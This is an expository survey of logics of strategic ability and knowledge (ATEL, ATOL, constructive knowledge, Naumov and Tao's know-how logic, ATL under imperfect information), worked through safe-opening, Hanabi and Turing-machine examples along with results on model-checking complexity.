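The solution is to copy the states. Splitting "same" into 00 and 11, and "different" into 01 and 10, gives the starting states in the example with the safe. Each clerk still confuses every "same" state with a "different" one, but no two clerks confuse the same pair. Epistemic logicians already knew how to do this in general. A coalition other than N can force Y at a copy of s if Y includes all copies of the states in some set that the coalition could force at s. Maximality again gives the powers of N. The construction does not need to copy any actions, and since the new functions are truly playable, a concurrent game with these powers exists.

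Van der Hoek and Wooldridge did not attempt a complete system for ATEL. Goranko, Jamroga and van Drimmelen proposed a system with individual and common knowledge in 2004, but Ågotnes and Alechina reported in 2015 that nobody had published a completeness proof for it.

### Strategies that agents could not knowingly follow

At 00, ⟨a⟩(open) is true because a can press "same", and at 01 it is true because a can press "different". So a knows that a can open the safe, and this is common knowledge. But a cannot tell 00 from 01, so a does not know which button to press. The truth condition for ⟨a⟩ allows the choice of button to depend on the actual state, including b's digit.

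The standard objection to ATEL is that its strategies may depend on things the agent cannot observe. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, attribute this objection to Jonker and Schobbens and agree with it. The usual fix is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge formulated the uniformity requirement themselves, but thought that no formula of ATEL expressed it. For the weaker requirement that agents have the same actions available at states they cannot tell apart, they suggested the formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψ ↔ K_i⟨⟨i⟩⟩ψ. Ågotnes showed in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-time Temporal Logic* that this formula does not correspond to the weaker requirement. The example with the clerks makes this plausible for concurrent game models. At 00 and 10, b has the same two actions,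 but b can bring it about that a knows p only at 00.

Ågotnes and Alechina defend the unrestricted operator as one of several useful notions. ⟨i⟩φ means that i has a suitable action, perhaps without knowing it, and K_i⟨i⟩φ means that i knows there is one. The first notion distinguishes agents who could succeed with enough information from those whom no information would help. Knowing *which* action works is a third notion, which effectivity functions cannot express because they do not record whether an agent uses the same action at two different states.

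### Do agents know the strategies being played?

Suppose b follows the strategy of showing the slip if the digit is 1 and waiting if it is 0. At 00, b waits. If a knows b's strategy, a can conclude that b's digit is 0 and press "same". Otherwise, a learns nothing from b's waiting.

Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, distinguish the *informed* and *uninformed* semantics of knowledge. In both, an agent knows φ if φ is true after every history it cannot distinguish from the actual one, but the informed semantics excludes histories that are inconsistent with the strategies being played. The informed semantics suits agents who have agreed on a plan, while the uninformed semantics suits distributed systems in which each component receives only its own program.

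All the epistemic extensions of ATL that Maubert and Murano knew of use the uninformed semantics. Research on distributed synthesis, the automatic construction of programs for several cooperating processes, uses the informed semantics, though often implicitly. It evaluates knowledge only in the histories that the constructed programs can produce.

With the informed semantics, distributed synthesis for goals that mention knowledge is undecidable even in hierarchical systems, where the agents can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as the one before. Maubert and Murano prove that it is decidable in these systems with the uninformed semantics, as a special case of a decidability theorem for a much richer language. The theorem requires strategies chosen further inside a formula to rely on at least as much information as those chosen outside, and statements about knowledge not to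 refer to strategies chosen outside them.

In the uninformed semantics, agents do not take even their own strategy into account, so they may consider it possible that they acted against it. If agents remember everything they observe and never change strategy, letting them also remember their own actions is enough to rule this out. A uniform strategy prescribes the same action at each stage of two histories that look the same to an agent. If the agent also took the same actions in both, then either both follow the strategy or neither does.

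### Strategies as part of the state

Huang and van der Meyden let formulas express knowledge of strategies. Each state in their models records the strategy each agent is using. The logic treats agent i's strategy as an additional agent, σ(i), whose only information is that strategy. The formula DK_{i,σ(j)}φ means that φ follows from i's observations together with j's strategy.

One of their examples concerns a secret bit s and a key bit k. An encryption program can send either the exclusive-or of s and k, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, or the opposite bit. An eavesdropper sees only the bit sent. The first strategy below always sends the exclusive-or, and the second does so only if k is 0:

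| Secret s | Key k | First strategy sends | Second strategy sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first strategy, either bit can be sent whatever the secret is. The second strategy sends the secret itself, so an eavesdropper who knows it is in use can read the secret. An eavesdropper who does not know which strategy is in use cannot deduce the secret, because the bit might have come from the first strategy. Under an ordinary knowledge operator, the system would therefore count as secure even if the attacker had planted the second strategy as a virus.

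With strategies in the state, knowledge operators can even express ability. Let e be an additional agent that always knows the current state of the system apart from the strategies. Huang and van der Meyden translate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ as

¬K_e¬DK_{e,σ(C)}ψ.

The part ¬K_e¬ selects some assignment of strategies without changing the current state. The rest of the formula means that this state and C's strategies together guarantee ψ. Model checking the full language is EXPSPACE-complete, so it may take exponential memory, even though agents know only what they currently observe. Polynomial memory is enough for some useful fragments.

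### Knowing who knows a strategy

In the informed semantics all strategies are common knowledge, while in the uninformed semantics no agent knows any agent's strategy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows everything in between by using an *information perspective*, which is a set of sequences of agents. The sequence ba means that b knows a's strategy, aba means that a knows that b knows it, and so on.

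In the simplest example, agent a chooses between an action that makes p true next and one that makes q true next, and a's strategy is to choose the first. If the perspective contains ba, agent b knows that p will be true next. If it doesn't, b knows only that p or q will be true next.

Longer sequences matter in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Cards must be played in ascending order, and hints are scarce. Player a sees that b holds a 1 and c holds a 2. A hint to c about the 2 can get both cards played, provided that b infers from it that she holds a 1. Suppose a's strategy is to give c this hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she has none. Sierra Miranda and Studer compare three cases:

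| What the players know about a's strategy | After the hint, b knows she has a 1 | Beforehand, a knows that b will know |
|---|---|---|
| b does not know it | no | no |
| b knows it, but a does not know that she does | yes | no |
| b knows it, and a knows that she does | yes | yes |

Only in the third case can a safely give the hint.

In this semantics, agents know what they know but may not know what they do not know, so the principle ¬K_iφ → K_i¬K_iφ can fail. An agent who has not been told a strategy considers it possible that she has been, because by definition the alternatives she considers may contain more information than she has. The principle holds if all strategies are common knowledge. A less drastic remedy would be to require that the alternatives match exactly what she has been told, and to admit only perspectives in which everything the agents supposedly know about each other's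 information is true. Indistinguishability would then be symmetric and transitive, which is enough for the principle to hold.

Sierra Miranda and Studer also study consensus between two agents, a and b, who have the inputs 0 and 1, have exchanged them reliably, and must agree on one of them. Agent a chooses the smaller number but does not announce the choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that a's decision is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is. If b does not know the strategy, b considers it possible that a chose the larger number. If b knows it but a does not know that b does, then a does not know that b knows the decision, and the same argument works at every further level. The result depends on a not announcing the choice, because if b could see the decision and both agents knew the rules of the game, the decision would be common knowledge whatever b knew about a's strategy.

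Sierra Miranda and Studer's language has operators for knowledge and for the next moment, but none for what a coalition can force. Without common knowledge, model checking is decidable. If knowledge operators are nested at most n deep, only sequences of up to n+2 agents can affect the truth of the formula, and each "next" operator lengthens the relevant histories by one move, so there are finitely many cases to check. With common knowledge, sequences of every length can matter, as in the consensus problem, and it is an open question whether model checking is still decidable. They suggest trying perspectives that consist of a finite set of sequences plus common knowledge of certain agents' strategies, since these have a finite description.

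## Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one works

When K_a⟨a⟩φ is true, a knows that it has an action that guarantees φ, but the right action may differ between the states a considers possible. To act on this knowledge, a needs a single action that guarantees φ in all of those states.

In one example, the code to a safe is either 0 or 1. Agent a can type a digit but does not know the code. Agent b knows the code but cannot type. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one locks it permanently.

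| State | a types 0 | a types 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **s0 (the code is 0)** | open | locked |
| **s1 (the code is 1)** | locked | open |

Agent a cannot tell s0 from s1, but b can. Let p mean that the safe is open. At s0 we can make two claims about a, which differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

- *Knowing that*: **for every** state t that a cannot tell from s0, **there is** an action of a that leads from t to a state where p is true, whatever the others do.
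- *Knowing how*: **there is** an action of a such that, **for every** state t that a cannot tell from s0, the action leads from t to a state where p is true, whatever the others do.

The first claim, K_a⟨a⟩p, is true because 0 works at s0 and 1 works at s1. The second is false because neither digit works at both states. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, illustrate the difference with a traveller at a fork who knows from a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which.

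### Uniform strategies

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart, which presupposes that the agent has the same actions available in both. In *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2003), Jamroga argued that only uniform strategies should count, and compared this rule with von Neumann and Morgenstern's information sets. An information set groups situations that look the same to a player, and a strategy must choose one action for the whole set.

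An agent knows how to achieve a goal only if a single uniform strategy succeeds from every state that the agent considers possible. The strategy "type 0 at both states" is uniform and opens the safe at s0, but that is not enough for the agent to know how to open it. Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007), in *Constructive Knowledge*, give the example of a robber facing a safe whose code is 23087. The robber has a uniform strategy that works, "type 23087", and knows that some such strategy exists, but cannot identify it.

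Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the next:

1. The agent has a uniform strategy that works and knows which one it is.
2. The agent knows that some uniform strategy works.
3. Some uniform strategy works, whether or not the agent knows this.
4. The agent might happen to act in a way that works, even if no uniform strategy prescribes it.

At s0, a has the last three levels but not the first. Levels 3 and 4 coincide for a single move but can differ over two moves. Suppose b first sets the code while a waits. Before b's move, a could succeed by typing whatever code b sets, but this plan is not uniform, and no uniform strategy is sure to work. Once b has set the code to 0, "type 0" is a uniform strategy that works. So a seems to gain an ability just by waiting, and Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that we should be careful when we speak of ability at levels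 2 and 3.

### Who has to recognize the strategy

For a group, we must also decide who has to know that the joint strategy works. *Agents that Know how to Play* (Jamroga and van der Hoek, 2004) introduced alternating-time temporal observational logic (ATOL), in which each ability operator specifies the coalition that acts, the agents who must know that the strategy works, and the kind of group knowledge they need. Each member's part of the strategy must be uniform for that member.

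| Who must recognize the strategy | It must work from | Can a and b open the safe at s0? |
|---|---|---|
| the members, by pooling their knowledge | every state that no member can tell from s0 | yes |
| every member separately | every state that some member cannot tell from s0 | no |
| the members, by common knowledge | every state that a chain of the members' confusions can reach from s0 | no |
| b alone, as leader | every state that b cannot tell from s0 | yes |

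*Pooled knowledge* suits a group that can talk before it acts. Naumov and Tao mention a panel of experts, who do best by combining what they know. This reading is weak because the conversation is not a move in the game, so a and b count as able to open the safe even if b has no way of telling a the code.

If the members cannot talk, we may require *every member* to recognize that the strategy works without relying on what the others say. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that Pierre-Yves Schobbens built this requirement into the ability operator of a simpler logic, ATL_ir.

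*Common knowledge* suits members who must coordinate without talking. Each member needs to know that the others recognize the same plan, that the others know everyone recognizes it, and so on. Naumov and Tao cite the Two Generals' Problem, in which two armies must attack together but can communicate only through unreliable messengers.

A variant of the safe example shows how this requirement differs from the previous one. Suppose that the code is 0, b has left a note with the code for a, and a has read it. Both agents know that typing 0 works. But b does not know whether a has read the note, and if a had not, a would consider it possible that the code is 1. So it is not common knowledge that typing 0 works.

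This also shows that common knowledge can be more than the task requires, since a can type 0 without it. It can also be unattainable. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, prove that two agents cannot attain common knowledge of the current state in a game where one acts without any information about the state and the other knows the state but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. Even when common knowledge is attained, it is not always enough. If two people must push the same one of two doors, it may be common knowledge that either door works if they push it together, and they may still choose different doors.

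The agents who recognize the strategy may be different from those who carry it out. In an example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, a company must decide how to start production but cannot tell whether the market is bad, favours small firms or is an oligopoly. One consultant can tell only whether it is an oligopoly, and another only whether it is bad. When the market favours small firms, neither consultant can identify the right decision alone, but together they can, because they can rule out the other two possibilities.

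### Constructive knowledge

ATOL needs a separate ability operator for every combination of group and kind of knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes get the same distinctions by combining one ability operator with new knowledge operators. They evaluate formulas at sets of states. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true at a set Q if C has one uniform joint strategy that guarantees ψ from every state in Q. The formula 𝕂_aφ, "a constructively knows φ", is true at s if φ is true at the set of all states that a cannot distinguish from s. The ordinary K_aφ requires φ to be true at each of those states separately. The term "constructive knowledge" comes from constructivism in mathematics, the view that one must construct an object to prove that it exists.

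At s0:

| Formula | In words | True? |
|---|---|---|
| K_a⟨a⟩p | a knows that some digit works. | yes |
| 𝕂_a⟨a⟩p | a knows a digit that works. | no |
| 𝕂_b⟨a⟩p | b knows a digit that works if a types it. | yes |
| K_a𝕂_b⟨a⟩p | a knows that b knows such a digit. | yes |
| 𝕂_a𝕂_b⟨a⟩p | a can pick out a digit that b knows to work. | no |

The language has constructive versions of pooled knowledge, what everybody knows, and common knowledge, so it can express all of ATOL's readings. It can also express some that ATOL cannot, such as a strategy that everybody knows everybody can recognize.

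Constructive knowledge can be false, because formulas are evaluated at sets and Jamroga and Ågotnes count ¬φ as true at a set whenever φ is not. Let q mean that the code is 0. Then q is not true at the set {s0, s1}, because it is false at s1, so ¬q is true at that set. Hence 𝕂_a¬q is true at s0, even though ¬q is false there.

The remedy is to ban formulas in which a negation follows a constructive operator directly or with only conjunctions in between. The restricted language is just as expressive, because 𝕂_a¬φ is equivalent to ¬𝕂_aφ, and 𝕂_a(φ∧ψ) to 𝕂_aφ ∧ 𝕂_aψ. In it, 𝕂_aφ → φ is valid. Jamroga and Ågotnes add that the banned formulas have no clear intuitive meaning.

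Ordinary knowledge is a special case of constructive knowledge, since K_aφ is equivalent to 𝕂_a⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(φUφ). The formula φUφ is true exactly when φ is true now, and the ability operator requires this to be checked at each state separately.

Model checking is harder than for ATL because the strategy must be uniform, so an algorithm cannot choose the action at each state independently. For memoryless strategies the problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. ATOL has the same complexity as ATL_ir, although its language is richer.

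### The logic of know-how

Naumov and Tao study know-how for single moves, using pooled knowledge. Their language has three operators: DK_C for distributed knowledge, ⟨C⟩ for the ordinary ability to force something, and H_C for know-how. (They write K_C and S_C for the first two.)

H_Cφ is true at s if and only if **there is** a joint action of C such that, **for every** state t that no member of C can distinguish from s, the action leads from t only to states where φ is true.

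At s0, H_a p is false, but H_{a,b} p is true. The games are serial and independent but may be nondeterministic. Besides the laws of propositional logic, the system has eleven axioms. Four are familiar laws of distributed knowledge: what a coalition knows is true, it knows what follows from its knowledge, it knows what it does not know, and larger coalitions know at least as much. The other seven are:

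| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨C⟩(φ→ψ) → (⟨D⟩φ→⟨C∪D⟩ψ), for C and D with no common member | Separate coalitions can combine their powers. |
| H_C(φ→ψ) → (H_Dφ→H_{C∪D}ψ), for C and D with no common member | Separate coalitions can combine their know-how. |
| ¬H_Cφ → DK_C¬H_Cφ | A coalition that does not know how to force φ knows that it does not. |
| H_Cφ → ⟨C⟩φ | A coalition can do what it knows how to do. |
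| H_C(φ→ψ) → (DK_C⟨∅⟩φ→H_Cψ) | If C knows that φ is unavoidable, knowing how to force φ→ψ is enough for knowing how to force ψ. |
| DK_∅φ → H_∅φ | If φ is true at every state, it will be true next, and no one has to do anything. |
| ¬⟨C⟩⊥ | No coalition can force a contradiction. |

The axiom DK_∅φ → H_∅φ depends on the empty coalition being unable to tell any two states apart, so that DK_∅φ means φ is true throughout the model. The rules let us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and infer both DK_Cφ and H_Cφ from a proof of φ.

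From these axioms we can prove H_Cφ → DK_C⟨C⟩φ, which says that if a coalition knows how to achieve φ, it also knows that it can. The example of the safe shows why the converse is not provable. We can also prove that a coalition keeps its know-how when it gains members.

### Building two states at once

To prove completeness, Naumov and Tao build a model for any formula that the axioms do not refute. The states correspond to maximal consistent sets of formulas, arranged in a tree so that the model treats distributed knowledge correctly. An action consists of a formula to vote for and a guess at the current state. If the current state contains ⟨C⟩φ, and all members of C vote for φ and guess the state correctly, the next state must contain φ. If the current state contains H_Cφ, the votes alone are enough. So an agent who can force φ without knowing how needs a lucky guess, like agent a at the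 safe.

The hard case is a state w that contains ¬H_Cψ. For every joint action of C, the model then needs a state w′ that C cannot tell from w, and a state w″, reachable from w′ by that action, where ψ is false. If we choose w′ first, it may contain formulas ⟨∅⟩φ that make every suitable w″ unreachable.

Naumov and Tao therefore construct the two sets together. They call a pair of sets (X, Y) *in harmony* if, for every finite part of Y, there is no proof from X that the formulas in that part cannot all be true at the next state. The axioms for combining know-how and for unavoidable facts ensure that the construction can start with such a pair. For each formula φ in turn, they then add either ¬⟨∅⟩φ to X or φ to Y, since at least one of these always preserves harmony. At the end, Y contains every formula that is unavoidable according to X.

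Members of C might still gain extra power by correctly guessing w′. To prevent this, the model includes one more copy of w′ than C has members, so at least one copy is a state that no member has guessed.

### What perfect recall adds

In this logic, agents know only what they can observe in the current state. Suppose a sets the code before approaching the safe and still cannot tell s0 from s1 afterwards. Then a knows how to make q true, by setting the code to 0, but will not know afterwards that q is true. H_a q is therefore true at the start, but H_a K_a q is false. H_a H_a p is also false, because once at the safe, a no longer knows which digit to type.

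*Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) evaluates formulas at histories instead of states. Two histories look the same to an agent if they have the same length, the agent cannot tell their corresponding states apart, and the agent took the same actions in both. With perfect recall, agent *a* remembers setting the code to 0, so all three formulas are true at the start.

The language of this second logic has only DK_C and H_C. It keeps the four axioms for distributed knowledge, the axiom for combining know-how and the one for the empty coalition. ¬H_C⊥ takes the place of ¬⟨C⟩⊥, and H_Cφ → DK_CH_Cφ takes the place of its negative counterpart, which follows from it. A single new axiom captures perfect recall:

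H_Dφ → H_D DK_Cφ, if C is nonempty and includes D.

If D knows how to make φ true, the members of C will know afterwards that φ is true, because together they remember what D did. C must be nonempty because an empty coalition has no members to remember anything. The system is complete, and the proof must construct whole histories instead of single states.

Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, had already found this law for the case C = D. They reinterpret ATL so that a coalition's members pool their knowledge and remember their observations and actions.

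### Uniform powers

The effectivity functions of coalition logic list what a coalition can force at a state, whether or not it knows how. To capture know-how, we can define the *uniform powers* of a coalition C at a state s as the sets X for which a single joint action of C guarantees a next state in X from every state that no member of C can distinguish from s. If U_s(C) is the family of these sets, then H_Cφ is true at s exactly when the set of states where φ is true belongs to U_s(C).

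At s0, the smallest powers of each kind are:

| Coalition | Ordinary powers | Uniform powers |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {open, locked} | {open, locked} |
| {a} | {open}, {locked} | {open, locked} |
| {b} | {open, locked} | {open, locked} |
| {a, b} | {open}, {locked} | {open}, {locked} |

Uniform powers are superadditive. Suppose C and D are disjoint, X is in U_s(C) and Y is in U_s(D). Then C has a joint action that guarantees X from every state C cannot rule out, and D has one that guarantees Y from every state D cannot rule out. C∪D can carry out both actions together. If C∪D cannot rule out a state, neither C nor D can rule it out, so both guarantees apply there and the next state lies in X∩Y. Naumov and Tao prove the corresponding law for H_C, and Jiang and colleagues prove it for their version of ATL.

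The proof works because a larger group has fewer states to consider. If every member must recognize the strategy, or if it must be common knowledge that the strategy works, adding members can only add states. Suppose that b, who knows the code, does the typing, and that a cannot rule out a state x in which the lock is broken and no digit opens the safe. Agent b can tell x from s0. At s0, b alone can force {open}, and a alone can force the set of all states. Superadditivity would then imply that the two together can force {open}. But they cannot, because a strategy that a recognizes must also work at x, where no strategy opens the safe. Superadditivity fails for the same reason when common knowledge is required.

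Jiang and colleagues argue for the same conclusion with a shell game, in which one guesser sees where the ball is and picks a shell while a second neither sees nor acts. They say that the first guesser can win alone, but the pair lacks this ability under most earlier semantics. They are right if the pair must choose a single joint action. In ATOL and ATL_ir, however, each member's strategy may depend on what that member sees. "Pick the shell with the ball" is then uniform for the first guesser, and both guessers know that it works. The broken-lock example does not depend on this difference.

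Maximality of the grand coalition fails even when agents pool their knowledge. Suppose b forgets the code. At s0 the safe may open next, so the empty coalition cannot force it to stay shut. But no digit works at both s0 and s1, so a and b together cannot uniformly force {open}.

Maximality can also fail when the agents know the state, because the empty coalition's uniform powers depend on what can happen anywhere in the model. Once the safe is locked for good, nobody can open it, but the empty coalition still cannot uniformly force it to stay shut, because it might open from s0. If we use the empty coalition's ordinary powers instead, maximality holds in deterministic games wherever the agents' pooled knowledge identifies the state.

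### Which uniform powers come from a game

A literature search found no theorem that characterizes uniform powers, though it did not cover work on know-how after 2017. Naumov and Tao's completeness theorem does not provide one, because its proof can add copies of states, whereas a representation theorem has to work with the given states and indistinguishability relations.

For serial and independent games that may be nondeterministic, like those of Naumov and Tao, we can adapt the game in which players name coalitions and sets. The following conditions are necessary and sufficient:

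- At every state, U_s satisfies liveness, safety, outcome monotonicity and superadditivity.
- U_s(∅) has a smallest member T.
- If no member of C can tell s from t, then U_s(C) = U_t(C).

These conditions are necessary because T is the set of states that can be reached in one move from anywhere in the model, and because C has to consider the same states at s and at t. To show that they are sufficient, we drop the numbers and picking rules from the naming game and change one other rule. Players may now name any set of states, but at state t, coalition C forms only if the set its members agree on is in U_t(C).

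If X is in U_s(C), the members of C can all name C and X. By the third condition, C then forms at every state it cannot rule out, so this joint action guarantees X at all of them. Conversely, suppose some joint action of C guarantees Y from all these states. Then it guarantees Y from s, so Y is in U_s(C) by the earlier argument about the naming game.

Deterministic games must meet at least one more condition. A joint action by all the agents leads to only one next state from each state. If their pooled knowledge leaves k states possible, every uniform power of the grand coalition must therefore include a uniform power with at most k members. The argument above does not show whether adding this condition is enough.

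It also does not characterize ordinary and uniform powers *together*, because the two always coincide in the game it constructs, whereas they differ for agent a in the safe example. They must coincide wherever a coalition's pooled knowledge identifies the state, so a joint characterization would have to account for how many states each coalition cannot tell apart.

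## Long-run control with partial information and limited memory

Agents who always know the current state need no memory to achieve the goals of ATL. Agents with partial information often need it, because earlier observations can give them information about the current state that their current observation lacks. Memory also makes it much harder to work out what agents can achieve. When several agents remember everything they observe but observe different things, no algorithm can answer every such question.

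### Four variants of ATL

The standard variants of ATL differ in whether agents have perfect or partial information, and whether they have perfect recall or no memory. Pierre-Yves Schobbens labelled each variant with two letters, I for perfect or i for partial ("imperfect") information, and R for perfect recall or r for no memory. In ATL_iR, for example, agents have partial information and perfect recall.

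When agents have partial information, their strategies must be uniform. With recall, this means that an agent must take the same action after any two histories that have the same length and look the same to it at every step.

Under partial information, we must also choose between two notions of ability, which Jamroga and Bulling call objective and subjective in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*. A coalition has objective ability if it has a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state, and subjective ability if it has one that succeeds from every state that some member of the coalition cannot tell from the actual one.

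The safe from the previous section shows how these choices matter, if we change one rule. A wrong digit no longer locks the safe but leaves it shut, with the same display as before. At the start, b sets the code to 0 or 1 while a waits. The next state is s0 or s1, which a cannot tell apart:

| State | a types 0 | a types 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **s0 (the code is 0)** | open | s0 |
| **s1 (the code is 1)** | s1 | open |

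Can a make sure that the safe opens eventually?

| Variant | From the start | From s0 |
|---|---|---|
| perfect information, with or without recall | yes | yes |
| partial information, recall | yes | yes |
| partial information, no memory, objective | no | yes |
| partial information, no memory, subjective | no | no |

With recall, agent a types 0 first and then 1. Without memory, a must repeat one digit forever, because the display looks the same after a failure as before it. Always typing 0 opens the safe from s0, which is enough for objective ability there, but it fails from s1.

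### Why "eventually" no longer unfolds

With perfect information, the states from which a can eventually make φ true obey the fixpoint law

⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ,

and the model-checking algorithm for ATL depends on it. Jamroga and Bulling show that the law fails in every variant with partial information.

The right-to-left direction fails for objective ability. In the original safe example, a wrong digit locks the safe for good. Suppose b sets the code first, and let p mean that the safe is open.

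1. If b sets the code to 0, the strategy "type 0" works from s0. If b sets it to 1, "type 1" works from s1. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is true at both states.
2. One of these states comes next whatever b does, so ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is true at the start.
3. A strategy that begins at the start must prescribe the same digit at s0 and s1, because a has seen the same things in both cases. Whichever digit it is, b may have set the other one. So ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is false at the start.

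With perfect information, we could combine the two strategies from step 1 into one. Here we cannot, because they prescribe different actions in situations that look the same to a. Recall does not help, because nothing a has observed so far distinguishes these situations.

For subjective ability, the left-to-right direction fails. Suppose that a reads the code, 0, on a note, and that the note disappears as the play moves on to s0. While reading, a knows that the strategy of waiting for one move and then typing 0 will work. But the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp on the right-hand side is evaluated afresh at s0, where it requires a strategy that works from every state that looks like s0 to a, including s1. No such strategy exists. So in the state where a reads the note, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp is true, while p and ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fp are false.

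Memoryless agents also lose the other direction. In an example from Jamroga and Bulling, a man at a shooting gallery wants to hit a rubber duck that sits in one of two cells. He can look into the cells, but they close again immediately. Once he has looked, he knows which way to shoot. Before he looks, he has no memoryless strategy that he knows will succeed, because the closed cells look the same to him after looking as before. For a single agent, the position is:

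| Implication | Objective | Subjective, recall | Subjective, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ → φ ∨ ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ | valid | fails | fails |
| ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ | fails | valid | fails |

Even φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ fails for subjective ability. If φ is true now but a does not know it, a may have no strategy that also works where φ is false.

The example of the note depends on evaluating formulas at states. Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, evaluate them at histories instead, so that agents keep what they have learned. They point out that a goal may still come true at different times in plays that look the same. Suppose a courier comes to the door exactly once, and a cannot see the door. Let φ mean that the courier is at the door. At state u the courier is there now, and at state v the courier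 will be there after one more move. The two states look the same to a. At v, a knows that φ is true now or will be after the next move, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ is true. But φ is false at v, and as far as a knows, the courier may already have left for good after the next move, so ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ is also false. The law therefore fails.

"Always" has no such problem. If formulas are evaluated at histories and agents remember their own actions, then

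⟨⟨a⟩⟩Gφ ↔ K_aφ ∧ ⟨a⟩⟨⟨a⟩⟩Gφ

is valid for subjective ability. An agent who knows how to keep φ true must know that φ is true now, and must still know how to keep it true after the first move. Conversely, a can join the strategies for later moves, since a needs only one for each sequence of observations. Putting K_aφ in place of φ does not repair the law for "eventually", because a never knows that the courier is at the door at that moment.

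### The cost of model checking

Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, gives the complexity of model checking for all these variants. Except where the table says "undecidable", the problem is complete for the class shown:

| Information and memory | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| perfect, none | P | PSPACE |
| perfect, recall | P | 2EXPTIME |
| partial, none | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
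| partial, recall | undecidable | undecidable |

For memoryless agents with partial information, a strategy is a short table with one action for each observation. An algorithm can guess the table and then check in polynomial time that every resulting play meets the goal, so deciding whether a single ability holds is in NP. A formula may contain many ability operators, and the inner ones must be evaluated before the outer ones. Checking a whole formula is therefore in Δ₂ᴾ, polynomial time with an NP oracle.

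With recall, a strategy assigns actions to infinitely many histories, so an algorithm cannot simply guess it. The problem is still decidable for a single agent, because the agent can keep track of the set of states it considers possible, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets. Undecidability requires at least two agents with different observations.

### A Turing machine made of misunderstandings

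Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman stated that model checking for ATL_iR is undecidable, based on an unpublished argument by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an unbounded tape of cells. A finite list of rules determines what the head writes, which internal state the machine enters and whether the head then moves left or right. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. Dima and Ţiplea turn each machine into a finite game with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 can keep a proposition *ok* true forever if and only if the machine never halts on an empty tape.

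No state of a finite game can store an unbounded tape, so the construction spreads the tape over many different plays. Each play represents one position: the left border, a cell, or a separator between two cells. Agent 3 chooses the position by deciding how long the play should alternate between a state that gives agent 1 a signal and a state that gives agent 2 a signal. Agents 1 and 2 notice only their own signals:

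| Position | Signals to agent 1 | Signals to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| left border | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| separator 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cell 3 | 3 | 2 |

Agent 1 therefore cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell the left border or a separator from the cell to its right. With recall, both can tell all other positions apart by counting signals.

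Suppose the head is on cell 2, the machine is in state q, and the rule for the symbol there is to enter state q′ and move right. The machine's step then takes two moves of the game:

1. In the play for cell 2, agent 1 must name this rule. Any other action leads to an error state, where *ok* is false. The cell receives its new symbol.
2. In the play for separator 2, agent 1 sees the same signals and so must name the same rule. This play moves to a state that records the rule.
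3. On the next move, agent 2 must name the recorded rule in the play for separator 2.
4. In the play for cell 3, agent 2 sees the same signals as in the play for separator 2, and so names the rule there too. The head is now on cell 3, and the machine is in state q′.

At all other existing positions, the only safe action is to do nothing. For a move to the left, agents 1 and 2 swap roles. If the machine halts, there is no safe action at the head's cell. If it runs forever, both agents can win by simulating the machine and counting moves. An algorithm for model checking ATL_iR would therefore decide whether the machine halts.

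Dima and Ţiplea note that the winning strategies are easy to compute. The difficulty comes from how the agents' different views link one play to the next. The proof works for both objective and subjective ability.

### Memory that is finite but unlimited

Perfect recall is an idealization, since no real device can store an unbounded history. Vester considers strategies with finitely many memory values. In such a strategy, each observation and the current memory value together determine the action and the new memory value. A strategy with one memory value is memoryless.

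Each additional memory value can enable an agent to achieve more. Suppose the code in the first example is one of n digits. The display never changes while the safe stays shut, so a strategy with k memory values starts to repeat after at most k rounds and can try at most k digits. Agent a therefore needs n memory values to be sure of opening the safe. Vester proves the same point with a game in which the player must wait for the right number of rounds and then press "go".

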